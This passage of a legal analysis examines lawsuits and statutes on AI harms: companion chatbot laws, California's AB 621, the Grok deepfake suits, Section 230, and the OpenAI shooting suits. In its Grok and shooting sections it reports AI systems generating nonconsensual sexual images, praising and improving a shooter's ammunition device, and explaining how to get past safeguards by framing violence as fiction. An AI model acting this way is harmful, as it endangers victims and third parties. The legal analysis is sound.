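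SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties toward users whom the operator knows to be minors and replaces them with new ones. Someone suing over a breach of the old duties could recover $1,000 without proving the amount lost, but a breach of the new duties brings only actual damages. The deletion has no delayed starting date, so by California's usual rule it takes effect on January 1, 2027, while the new duties do not start until July 1. For those six months, operators will apparently owe known minors no special duties under either law.

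One provision of SB 1119 makes lawsuits easier to win. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the records for at least three years in a form that others can use. Without those records, parents would have little chance of showing what the chatbot told their child.

Washington created no new right to sue. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) instead declares a violation to be an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which both the attorney general and private plaintiffs can enforce. A private plaintiff under that act normally has to prove five things:

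1. an unfair or deceptive act
2. in trade or commerce
3. that affects the public interest
4. an injury to the plaintiff's business or property
5. a causal link between the act and the injury

HB 2225 settles the first three in advance, but the fourth is a serious obstacle. In *Ambach v. French* (2009), a patient sued her surgeon under the Consumer Protection Act after an operation went wrong, and the Washington Supreme Court held that the costs of a personal injury are not an injury to business or property. The girl could therefore probably recover her legal fees and her $40, which a judge could raise to $120, but not the therapy bill. Although the law's opening findings concern suicide and emotional dependency, the parents of a child who died would have to rely on tort law for nearly everything.

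Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists California and Washington as the states with statutory damages. But the enacted texts show that Oregon has them and Washington does not, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) reports.

### Ten thousand users and one missing notice

California's *SB 243* requires operators to tell users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors." Suppose an operator omits this notice from an app used by 10,000 Californians, who each open it 20 times and send 30 messages each time. Of these users, 500 are parents who each paid $60 for a family subscription they would not have bought had they seen the notice, so their losses total $30,000. The amount the operator owes depends on who counts as injured and on the meaning of "violation," which the law does not define.

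| What counts as one violation | If all 10,000 users can recover | If only the 500 parents can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Each user who never saw the notice | $10 million | $500,000 |
| Each session without the notice | $200 million | $10 million |
| Each message without the notice | $6 billion | $300 million |

An operator might argue that a single missing notice is a single violation, however many people used the app. That argument would probably not help much, because SB 243 gives the $1,000 to each injured person who sues. The total would therefore match the first row.

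Lawyers who advise companies take the larger figures seriously. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* warns that if each message counts as a separate violation under Oregon's similar clause, one user's claim could reach tens of thousands of dollars. Illinois courts have already had to decide how to count violations of the state's biometric privacy law. For this notice, though, counting by user is the best reading, because SB 243 requires the notice to appear on the app, browser or other format people use to reach the chatbot, and does not require the operator to repeat it at every session.

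An operator may violate a recurring duty more than once. Oregon requires a reminder at least every three hours when the operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor. A 14-year-old who chatted for nine hours without a reminder could plausibly claim three violations and $3,000.

The injury requirement should exclude most of the 10,000. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court used the federal test of concrete harm to interpret "injury in fact" in the state's Unfair Competition Law. It held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had suffered such an injury. The 500 parents are in a similar position. The other 9,500 used the app without losing money or being harmed, and not receiving one sentence of information is unlikely to count as an injury. However, SB 243 does not add the Unfair Competition Law's requirement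 of lost money or property, so a teenager in real distress could qualify without any financial loss.

The requirement also makes a class action harder to organize. Some parents might have refused the subscription after seeing the notice and others might not, and judges hesitate to certify a class when the main question has to be answered separately for each member.

The most likely total is therefore $500,000, almost 17 times what the parents lost. That is the right amount under Polinsky and Shavell's formula if operators pay for about 6 percent of such omissions. That rate is believable for a notice that few people would realize was missing, but nobody could defend the $300 million figure in the same way.

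### When the victim is a stranger

These laws mainly protect the person talking to the chatbot. Suppose a man describes his plan for an attack to a companion chatbot, the chatbot encourages him, and he then stabs a neighbor.

The neighbor does not have to be a user to sue in California or Oregon. California's SB 243 gives the right to sue to any "person," and Oregon's law gives it to any "individual," although Miller Nash describes Oregon's right as belonging to a "user." But he can sue only if his injury resulted from a violation. Both laws require disclosures and a protocol on suicide and self-harm, but neither requires an operator to stop its chatbot from encouraging violence against other people, so the chatbot could encourage the stabbing without breaking either law.

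A stranger has a better claim if the attacker is also suicidal. If an operator has no suicide protocol and a user deliberately drives into oncoming traffic, the driver of the other car can argue that a referral to a crisis line might have prevented the crash. The operator would reply that the legislature meant the protocol to protect users. Neither law's text limits the right to sue in that way, but the injured driver would still have to prove that the referral would have worked.

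Washington requires an injury to business or property, and the neighbor's own injuries do not qualify. A shopkeeper would meet that requirement if a user burned down the store, and in *Panag v. Farmers Insurance* (2009) the state's supreme court allowed claims by people who had no business relationship with the defendant. But HB 2225 has no general rule against encouraging violence either, so the shopkeeper would need to trace the fire to some other violation. Tennessee's SB 1580 would help only someone who could trace a loss of money or property to a false claim that the AI was a therapist.

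New Hampshire's law forbids encouraging a child to commit "any crime of violence against another person." But the company is liable only to the child it encouraged, or to the child's parent or next friend. If a chatbot urges a 15-year-old to stab a classmate and he does, the company is liable under this law to the attacker's family but not to the classmate.

SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging a child to "cause physical or severe emotional harm to others." The law gives the right to sue to "a child who suffers an actual harm" and defines a child as any person under 18. Elsewhere it refers to a "child user," so the broader word "child" seems to include children who never used the app. On that reading, if a user stabbed a 17-year-old classmate and a teacher, the classmate could sue under SB 1119 but the teacher could not. An operator would argue that the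 legislature meant only child users, and a court might agree. The teacher could still sue for ordinary negligence and cite the violation as evidence of carelessness, because SB 1119 preserves duties and remedies under other laws.

The grandmother who lost $9,000 to a cloned voice would get nothing under any of these statutes, because the video-dubbing app used to clone the voice was not a companion chatbot and was not advertised as a therapist.

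### Operators and developers

SB 243 defines an operator as whoever offers a companion chatbot platform to users in California, according to a California Legislature analysis. If a small company buys access to a developer's model and uses it to build a companion app, the small company plainly fits that definition. The law probably doesn't cover the developer, because it provides a model to the company rather than a chatbot platform to users.

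Washington's definition of an operator is slightly more helpful to a plaintiff, because it includes anyone who "controls access to" a companion chatbot. A plaintiff could argue that a developer has this control because it can cut off the small company's access to the model, and the app would stop working. But a court that accepted this argument would also have to explain why the company that rents out the servers is not an operator. The same section excludes any "operator, developer, or agent" from the definition of a user, so the legislators knew about developers and still placed no duties on them. Oregon's definition also mentions control, and a plaintiff there would face much the same objection.

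A developer that runs its own chatbot can count as its operator. Whether a general-purpose assistant counts as a companion varies by state. Future of Privacy Forum describes the California and Washington definitions as based on what a chatbot can do, and Oregon's as based on how it behaves. Oregon's law covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship in all three of these ways: remembering earlier sessions to personalize the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. An assistant that never asks unprompted questions about the user's feelings would fall outside Oregon's law but might still be covered by California's or Washington's.

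The operator definitions often put the liability on the company with less ability to fix the problem. A deployer can add a notice or a link to a crisis line, but it may be unable to retrain a model that flatters lonely teenagers. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns that companies licensing a chatbot may have limited knowledge of its design and limited control over it, and advises them to check which party their contracts hold responsible. A deployer with bargaining power can make the developer promise to reimburse it for damages. A small deployer may have to accept the developer's standard terms. If it goes bankrupt, the injured user is left with whatever tort claim she has against the developer.

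Tennessee's SB 1580 is the exception, since it applies to anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system. At a committee hearing described by LexBlog (2026), Senator Bo Watson raised concerns that these words could apply to developers independently and that the bill might stifle innovation. If the ban covers only a company's own advertising, the risk to developers is smaller than he feared, because a developer would not break the law when an app maker markets the model as a therapist. The risk would be larger if a court treated the chatbot's own statements as representations to the public. TACIR describes the act as a ban on a chatbot "presenting itself" as a mental health professional, which is closer to the second reading.

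### Suits and constitutional challenges

The Oregon and Washington laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody can yet have sued over a violation of either. The duties that families can enforce under SB 1119 start six months later. Of the laws in this group, private plaintiffs could have used only SB 243 and Tennessee's SB 1580 in 2026. It is unclear how often they have done so, or whether any company has challenged one of these laws in court. The wrongful-death suits against chatbot makers rest mainly on tort law.

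A company that challenged these laws would probably rely on the First Amendment. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have usually let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services, and that a chatbot is not human is clearly such a fact. California's warning about minors is closer to an opinion, which makes it easier to challenge. Washington's rule against "excessive praise" to minors is more vulnerable still, because it restricts what the chatbot may express and leaves operators to guess how much praise is excessive.

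Oregon's law would be harder to challenge before it is enforced. A company that wants a court to block a state law in advance normally sues the official in charge of enforcing it, but Oregon gave no official that job. The company may have to wait until a user sues it and then argue in its defense that the law is unconstitutional.

Federal policy threatens these laws less than it threatens most state AI rules. TACIR notes that a recent executive order seeks to preempt most state regulation of AI but makes an exception for child safety. An executive order also cannot cancel a state statute by itself. But if Congress writes the same policy into law, the exception may not cover all of SB 243 and its counterparts in Oregon and Washington, because they also protect adults.

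## Sexual deepfakes: California's AB 621 and the suits over Grok

The chatbot laws mainly protect chatbot users, but the victim of a sexual deepfake, a realistic fake that shows a real person naked or having sex, may never have used the product that made it. California already let these victims sue whoever made and published the deepfake. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, also lets them sue anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the making and publishing.

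The word "recklessly" matters most for third-party misuse. Common-law aiding and abetting generally requires knowledge of the wrong, so a company is safer if it doesn't check for misuse. A company that sees an obvious risk and ignores it can be reckless without knowing of any particular victim.

A plaintiff who has suffered harm can recover either her proven losses, including emotional distress, or statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000 for each "work." The maximum rises to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice, which includes despicable conduct in knowing disregard of her rights. She can also recover the defendant's profits, punitive damages and her legal fees. If a man posts six fake nudes of a coworker and each is a separate work, she can claim between $9,000 and $300,000 in statutory damages, or up to $1.5 million with malice. Unlike the $1,000 awards in the chatbot laws, these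 sums could be large enough for a lawyer to take one person's case. Public prosecutors can also sue, for $25,000 per violation or $50,000 with malice, without proving that anyone suffered actual harm.

### A website, its host and a general-purpose model

Suppose a website charges $10 to make a fake nude image of the person in any photo. A man uploads a picture of Maya, a nurse in Fresno, and posts the result on a public forum. Maya can sue him if she can identify him. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites testimony that more than half of victims do not know who made the fake.

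The website's owner is the easiest company to sue. AB 621 defines a "deepfake pornography service" as one whose primary purpose is to create sexual deepfakes. The law treats the owner of such a service as having created and intentionally published the image, and presumes that the owner knew Maya had not consented. The owner can rebut that presumption only with Maya's express written consent. A notice forbidding users to upload images of people without their permission is no defense. Maya's main difficulty will be collecting the money, since the owner may be anonymous or abroad.

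The site's hosting company is easier to find, but it may have 100,000 customers and not know what this one does. Under AB 621, Maya or a public prosecutor can send the host evidence that it is providing services to an illegal deepfake pornography site. If the host does not take all necessary steps to stop within 30 days, the law presumes that it knowingly facilitated or recklessly abetted the violations. The same rule covers other companies that keep the site running, such as a payment processor.

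Maya's notice has to name the site, describe in general terms what the host supplies, and include her contact details. A complaint from a journalist or an advocacy group does not start the 30 days. But the evidence can come from "a depicted individual," who apparently need not be the person who later sues, so one woman's email could help every later victim of the same site. The host has to drop the customer, which is a broader remedy than removing a picture. That makes sense for a site built to make fake nudes of people, though a cautious host might also drop a lawful site after a false report.

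If the man had used a general-purpose image model, which most people use for advertisements and birthday cards, Maya would lose both presumptions because the model's primary purpose is not sexual. She would have to prove her case against the developer in the ordinary way.

If the model returns the fake privately to the man, the developer has arguably created it but has not published it. Maya would then have to show that the developer knowingly or recklessly helped him publish it, and if he never published it, she has no claim against either of them under AB 621. She has a better case if the product itself posts the image publicly. A developer whose filters the man evaded with a trick is probably not reckless, but one that leaves the feature running through a week of complaints may be.

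A developer that sells the undressing site access to its model also provides a service that keeps the site running, so Maya's notice should start the 30 days for it too. A developer that published its model for anyone to download has no service to withdraw, so the presumption fits it poorly, and Maya would have to prove that it was reckless when it released the model.

### The suits over Grok

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July. Users of the social network X could tag Grok under someone's photo and ask it to edit the picture, and the result appeared as a public reply. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, image generation opened to all X users in December 2025, and xAI restricted it again on January 8. A study cited by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office estimated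 that Grok produced 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

Many of those images would probably fall outside AB 621. The law covers visible genitals, pubic areas, anuses and female nipples, and listed sexual acts, but many of the Grok edits put people in bikinis, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). Victims of those edits need another claim, such as negligence or a design defect.

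Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York in January 2026, claiming among other things that Grok's design was unreasonably dangerous. xAI sued her in Texas, alleging that she breached its terms of service by filing in New York. She called that suit "jurisdictional bullying," and in August xAI asked the Texas court to let it proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. Her own case is also being transferred to Texas. In July, a New York federal judge refused to pause the transfer while a federal appeals court considered her petition against it, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

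The proposed class action *Doe v. X.AI* has stayed in California. The January 23 complaint accuses xAI of omitting safeguards to profit from humiliating images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). The case now has four plaintiffs. Three are X users who found altered versions of their photos in the first days of January, and one of them, from Ohio, counted at least six. The fourth, who is not alleged to be an X user, says her father used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a child. She learned of it after police arrested him.

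xAI asked the judge, P. Casey Pitts, to send the case to the Northern District of Texas, where X's terms have told users to sue since November 2024. It argued that the three users had each clicked "Got it" on two notices of updated terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens, and that one plaintiff joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that X's choice of court was "a form of judge shopping." Pitts refused both to transfer the case and to pause it for related criminal proceedings, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

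Other judges have disagreed about such terms. Three judges in the same California district had already enforced X's Texas clause. A fourth refused in August to enforce Grok's terms in a privacy case because neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen displayed them conspicuously enough (PPC Land, *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*). A non-user, such as the fourth plaintiff in *Doe*, can normally avoid these disputes.

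xAI also tried to make the plaintiffs use their real names. On July 30 Pitts let them remain anonymous, finding their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. A right to sue is worth little to a deepfake victim if using it attaches her name to the pictures permanently. AB 621 has no rule on pseudonyms, so plaintiffs have to ask the judge.

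The Tennessee teenagers' case is closer to the problem of one company developing a model and another deploying it. Three girls sued xAI in California on March 16, alleging that its model powered another company's app, which someone used to make sexual images of them, according to KUOW's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. FindLaw reports that their 13 counts range from child pornography offenses to intentional infliction of emotional distress. Plaintiffs from Wyoming and Wisconsin joined them in July, according to NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*.

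The amended complaint adds a second developer, Stability AI, which publishes its image models for download. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, alleges that Stability trained its models on child abuse images and released them without adequate safeguards, and that other companies built undressing apps on them. Unlike Stability, xAI could have cut off the app in the teenagers' case if it ran the model on its own servers.

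More plaintiffs have followed, including two Arkansas families and a British member of Parliament. SpaceX has set aside over half a billion dollars for these and other claims, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies in November. xAI blames its users. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, the first such case, according to Stanciuc's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026).

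### Section 230 and who made the picture

The biggest legal obstacle for many of these plaintiffs is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996 to protect websites from liability for what other people post on them. Under the Ninth Circuit's test in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), which applies in California's federal courts, a company is immune if it meets three conditions:

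1. It provides an interactive computer service, such as a website.
2. The plaintiff's claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Another "information content provider" supplied that information.

If an X user posts a lie about his neighbor, X meets all three conditions, and the neighbor can sue only the user, even after telling X about the lie. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a prankster posted advertisements on AOL for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared and he received death threats. A federal appeals court held AOL immune, reasoning that liability after notice would push companies to delete anything anybody complained about.

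That reasoning threatens AB 621's 30-day rule, because AB 621 exempts conduct that Section 230 protects. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit applied Section 230 immunity to both a web host and a payment processor. Maya would answer that she is suing the host for renting servers to an unlawful business after a warning, which is not publishing. Her argument is reasonable, but the host has stronger precedents, so the 30-day rule may be more useful for getting hosts to drop customers than for winning damages.

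The site itself and xAI would have to satisfy the third condition. Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. More than one person or company can therefore be a provider of the same content, and a company that helped create it has no immunity for it.

To decide whether a company helped too much to keep its immunity, courts ask whether it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website made people choose their sex and sexual orientation from menus and say whether they had children, then used the answers to match them with housing. The Ninth Circuit denied immunity for those questions, which the plaintiffs said violated housing discrimination law, but granted it for an open comment box where users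 wrote whatever they liked. As an example, the court said that an editor who deletes "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting is responsible for the message, because the edit made it defamatory.

A Grok image is arguably the user's content, because he chose the victim, uploaded her photo and typed the instruction. Grok would have followed a request to add a hat in the same way. *Roommates* itself protects neutral tools. Under that decision, an ordinary search engine does not contribute to discrimination when a user searches for a "white roommate." In its Minnesota complaint, xAI described Grok's output as "images and videos that users create."

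The argument for treating the image as the company's content is that the user supplied only a photo of a clothed woman and perhaps three words, while the model added the naked body that makes the picture unlawful. Unlike a search engine, which finds existing pages, the model made a new picture. Former congressman Chris Cox and Senator Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Techdirt's *liability* recounts a similar result under German law, where a Munich court held that Google's AI-written search summaries were Google's own content.

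The company's argument is the weaker one, at least for nudity. The user's guilt does not help the company, because the definition covers anyone responsible even "in part." The argument would be weaker still if plaintiffs prove that Grok's "spicy mode" was built to produce nudity, because a ready-made option for unlawful content resembles the menus in *Roommates*. The same argument is stronger for a writing tool that only corrects the spelling of a user's lie.

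Both sides in the Minnesota litigation have taken positions that could hurt them in a Section 230 case. To defend its law, Minnesota argues that Grok's image generator is a tool that merely helps users make content. It quotes *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit used that reasoning to give a website immunity. If a judge accepted this argument in the victims' cases, xAI would benefit. But if xAI claims the images as its own protected speech, it would have trouble arguing in another court that only its users were speaking.

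### Suing over the design

A plaintiff can also try to avoid Section 230 by making a claim that does not depend on publishing. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) arose from a crash in Wisconsin that killed three young men when their car, which had been traveling at more than 120 miles an hour, hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo. The parents of two of the men alleged that Snap knew many users believed the app rewarded them for passing 100 miles an hour.

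The trial court dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. The parents were suing Snap as the maker of a dangerous product, and Snap could have fixed the product without reviewing or removing anyone's messages. Snap had also built the speed filter itself. The decision let the case proceed, but the parents still had to prove that the filter was defective and that it caused the crash.

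Lawyers have since used the same route against social media companies. In 2026 a young woman won a verdict in Los Angeles against Meta and Google for harm to her mental health. In June, Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. This argument has some force because a feed without content would not be addictive. It would be much harder to make about Grok, whose alleged defect is that it produces the harmful image itself.

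A plaintiff in a design case often has to show that a safer design was feasible. xAI may already have supplied some of that evidence. It restricted the feature on January 8, and according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, it said in the Minnesota case that undressing people was part of an image-editing function it can switch off selectively. A victim could argue that xAI should have switched it off before the launch.

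The location of St. Clair's case now matters because *Lemmon* binds federal trial judges in California but not in Texas, where appeals go to the Fifth Circuit. In *Doe v. Snap* (2023), the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a design claim by a boy whose teacher had used Snapchat to groom him. St. Clair can distinguish that case because the harmful messages came from the teacher, but in Texas she would start in a weaker position than the plaintiffs in *Doe v. X.AI*.

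Plaintiffs in California gained another advantage in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's rejection of its Section 230 defense. The court described Section 230 as a defense against liability, not a right to avoid the lawsuit, according to Techdirt's *section 230*. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that small websites will have to pay for long lawsuits over their users' speech. That cost is serious for a forum with three employees, but a company of SpaceX's size is more likely to feel pressure to settle before its internal documents come out.

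### Minnesota's ban and the bill in Congress

Minnesota has gone further than California. Its *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, which the governor signed on May 7, 2026, forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" an image of an identifiable person. The law has no primary-purpose test, and a victim does not have to show that the company knew or was reckless, or that anyone published the image.

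| Company | California's AB 621 | Minnesota's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Site built to undress people | Liable unless it has the person's written consent | Liable |
| The site's host | Presumed to have helped if it continues 30 days after receiving evidence | Liable only if it controls the site |
| General-purpose image tool | Liable if it publishes the fake and should have known there was no consent, or knowingly or recklessly helps someone who publishes it | Liable if users can undress people with it |
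| Model published for download | Liable only for knowing or reckless help | Exempt if undressing someone with it takes technical skill |

The Minnesota exemption protects photo-editing software that requires real skill, but it may also protect the open models behind many undressing apps. The apps' owners would still be liable. A victim can recover up to three times her actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The law sets no minimum award, so she has to prove her distress to a court. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use.

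xAI sued the attorney general on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block it. On September 4 he said that if xAI had really feared irreparable harm it would have sued sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide the constitutional question, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

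The hold may not stop private suits. xAI sued only the attorney general, and an injunction ordinarily binds only the parties and people acting with them. A woman whose picture someone nudified in September could argue that she can still sue in a Minnesota court. xAI could still raise the First Amendment and Section 230 there, since the Minnesota law also leaves federal immunity intact.

Congress has so far chosen public enforcement. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule, and the act gives victims no right to sue.

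The DEFIANCE Act, a federal bill, would let victims of sexual deepfakes claim $150,000 from anyone who published a deepfake of them, or knowingly made one in order to publish it, if that person knew of the lack of consent or recklessly ignored it. The sum rises to $250,000 if the deepfake is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed the bill without objection on January 13, 2026, while the Grok images were still in the news. An earlier version died in the House in the previous Congress, and it is unclear whether the House has voted on this one.

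The act is aimed mainly at individuals who make and share the images. It has no equivalent to AB 621's liability for facilitators or its 30-day rule, and it leaves Section 230's protection in place. Maya could sue the man who posted her picture if she found him. To win against the developer of a general-purpose model, she would have to persuade a court that the company "knowingly" produced the picture, even though its software answers millions of requests automatically.

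## The Tumbler Ridge and Florida State shooting suits against OpenAI

Unlike the Grok suits, which concern pictures that a model made, the suits over the Tumbler Ridge and Florida State mass shootings concern killings carried out by people. The victims argue that ChatGPT helped the shooter or that its developer, OpenAI, should have called the police. The chatbot laws do little for these victims, so they rely mainly on tort law.

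On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, injured about two dozen other people and shot herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning," according to a complaint that Bond describes in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

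OpenAI does not dispute that it banned the shooter's account and did not alert the police, but it disputes the plaintiffs' account of how it made that decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized to the town for not alerting the police. The plaintiffs say that two employees who read the conversations thought the shooter posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Newer complaints allege that the company's public relations and policy team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the safety staff. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold for a report, which the Prince Albert Daily Herald's *When ChatGPT becomes your therapist* gives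 as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others."

Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device the Tumbler Ridge shooter had made with a 3D printer "super cute" and later advised her on improving it, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The magazine also reported that ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. Those reports relied partly on unnamed sources.

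The Florida State University suits depend more heavily on the chatbot's answers. A gunman killed two people on the university's Tallahassee campus in April 2025, and the suits say that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. Florida's attorney general is criminally investigating OpenAI over the shooting, and in June 2026 the state filed a civil suit accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, without warning users of its dangers. Unless OpenAI's staff had read the accused gunman's conversations before the attack, the victims cannot argue that the company knew about a particular dangerous person, as the Tumbler Ridge families do. They have to show that the answers made the attack easier or more likely. OpenAI can reply that a search engine would have given him the same facts.

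### Where the Tumbler Ridge cases belong

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, claiming among other things that the defendants failed to notify the police and aided and abetted the Tumbler Ridge shooting. On September 2, thirty students, teachers and other witnesses filed their own suits in federal court in San Francisco, bringing the total to 37 (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued later that month (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*), and so did the local school district. By November there were 41 suits.

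OpenAI responded in September with dozens of motions to dismiss. It argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the cases involve the province's police, schools, gun rules and mental health care (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). An American judge can dismiss a case on this ground, called forum non conveniens, if a foreign court can provide a remedy and is clearly more convenient. The victims could then sue again in Canada.

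The individual plaintiffs replied on November 5 that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. They added that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules, some families could recover little more than funeral costs. The province generally compensates relatives for lost financial support and not for grief, so damages for a child's death are low.

The families' better argument is the location of the reviewers. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the Supreme Court held that less generous law abroad should normally carry little weight, unless the foreign remedy is so poor that it amounts to none. The court also gave less deference to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court. But OpenAI's claim that British Columbia's interest outweighs California's is harder to defend now that British Columbia has itself sued in California.

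In a November 18 filing, OpenAI also argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret and ordered their release on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. Her order does not decide whether the suits can continue.

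### A duty to warn

American tort law generally does not require anyone to control another person or warn others about him. If a woman in a bar overhears a stranger threatening to shoot his neighbor and does nothing, the neighbor's family cannot sue her. The main exception is a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the victim. A jail, for example, must take reasonable care to stop one prisoner from attacking another.

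The best-known extension of that exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians asked campus police to detain him, but the police let him go after he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even if the victim, like Tarasoff, was never a patient.

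*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior 2026) counts 29 states that impose such a duty on therapists and 17 that permit a warning without requiring it. California put its rule into a statute in 1985. A therapist there can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on *Tarasoff*. He argues that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. That is a good reply to a claim under the statute, but *Tarasoff* applied a general rule about special relationships. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court again treated that rule as covering more than a fixed list of professions. The families need to persuade Corley that a chatbot company's relationship with a user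 is similar enough to those courts already recognize.

| | What it knows about the danger | What it can do | Duty to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapist | Hears the patient at length and has training in judging risk | Warn the victim and police, or seek confinement | Yes in California, if the patient threatens an identifiable victim |
| Landlord | Usually little | Evict | Only in narrow cases |
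| Telephone company | Normally nothing about what callers say | Cut off service | Normally none |
| Chatbot company | Stores the conversations; software flags some and staff read a few | Refuse requests, close the account, call the police | Unsettled |

Stacey's comparison is weakest for the chatbot, which has no license, no training in threat assessment and no legal responsibility of its own, and stronger for OpenAI's employees. If the complaints are right, trained reviewers read a particular person's messages, concluded that she was dangerous and recommended calling the police. That is close to what Poddar's clinicians did. However, the reviewers never met her and were not responsible for treating her.

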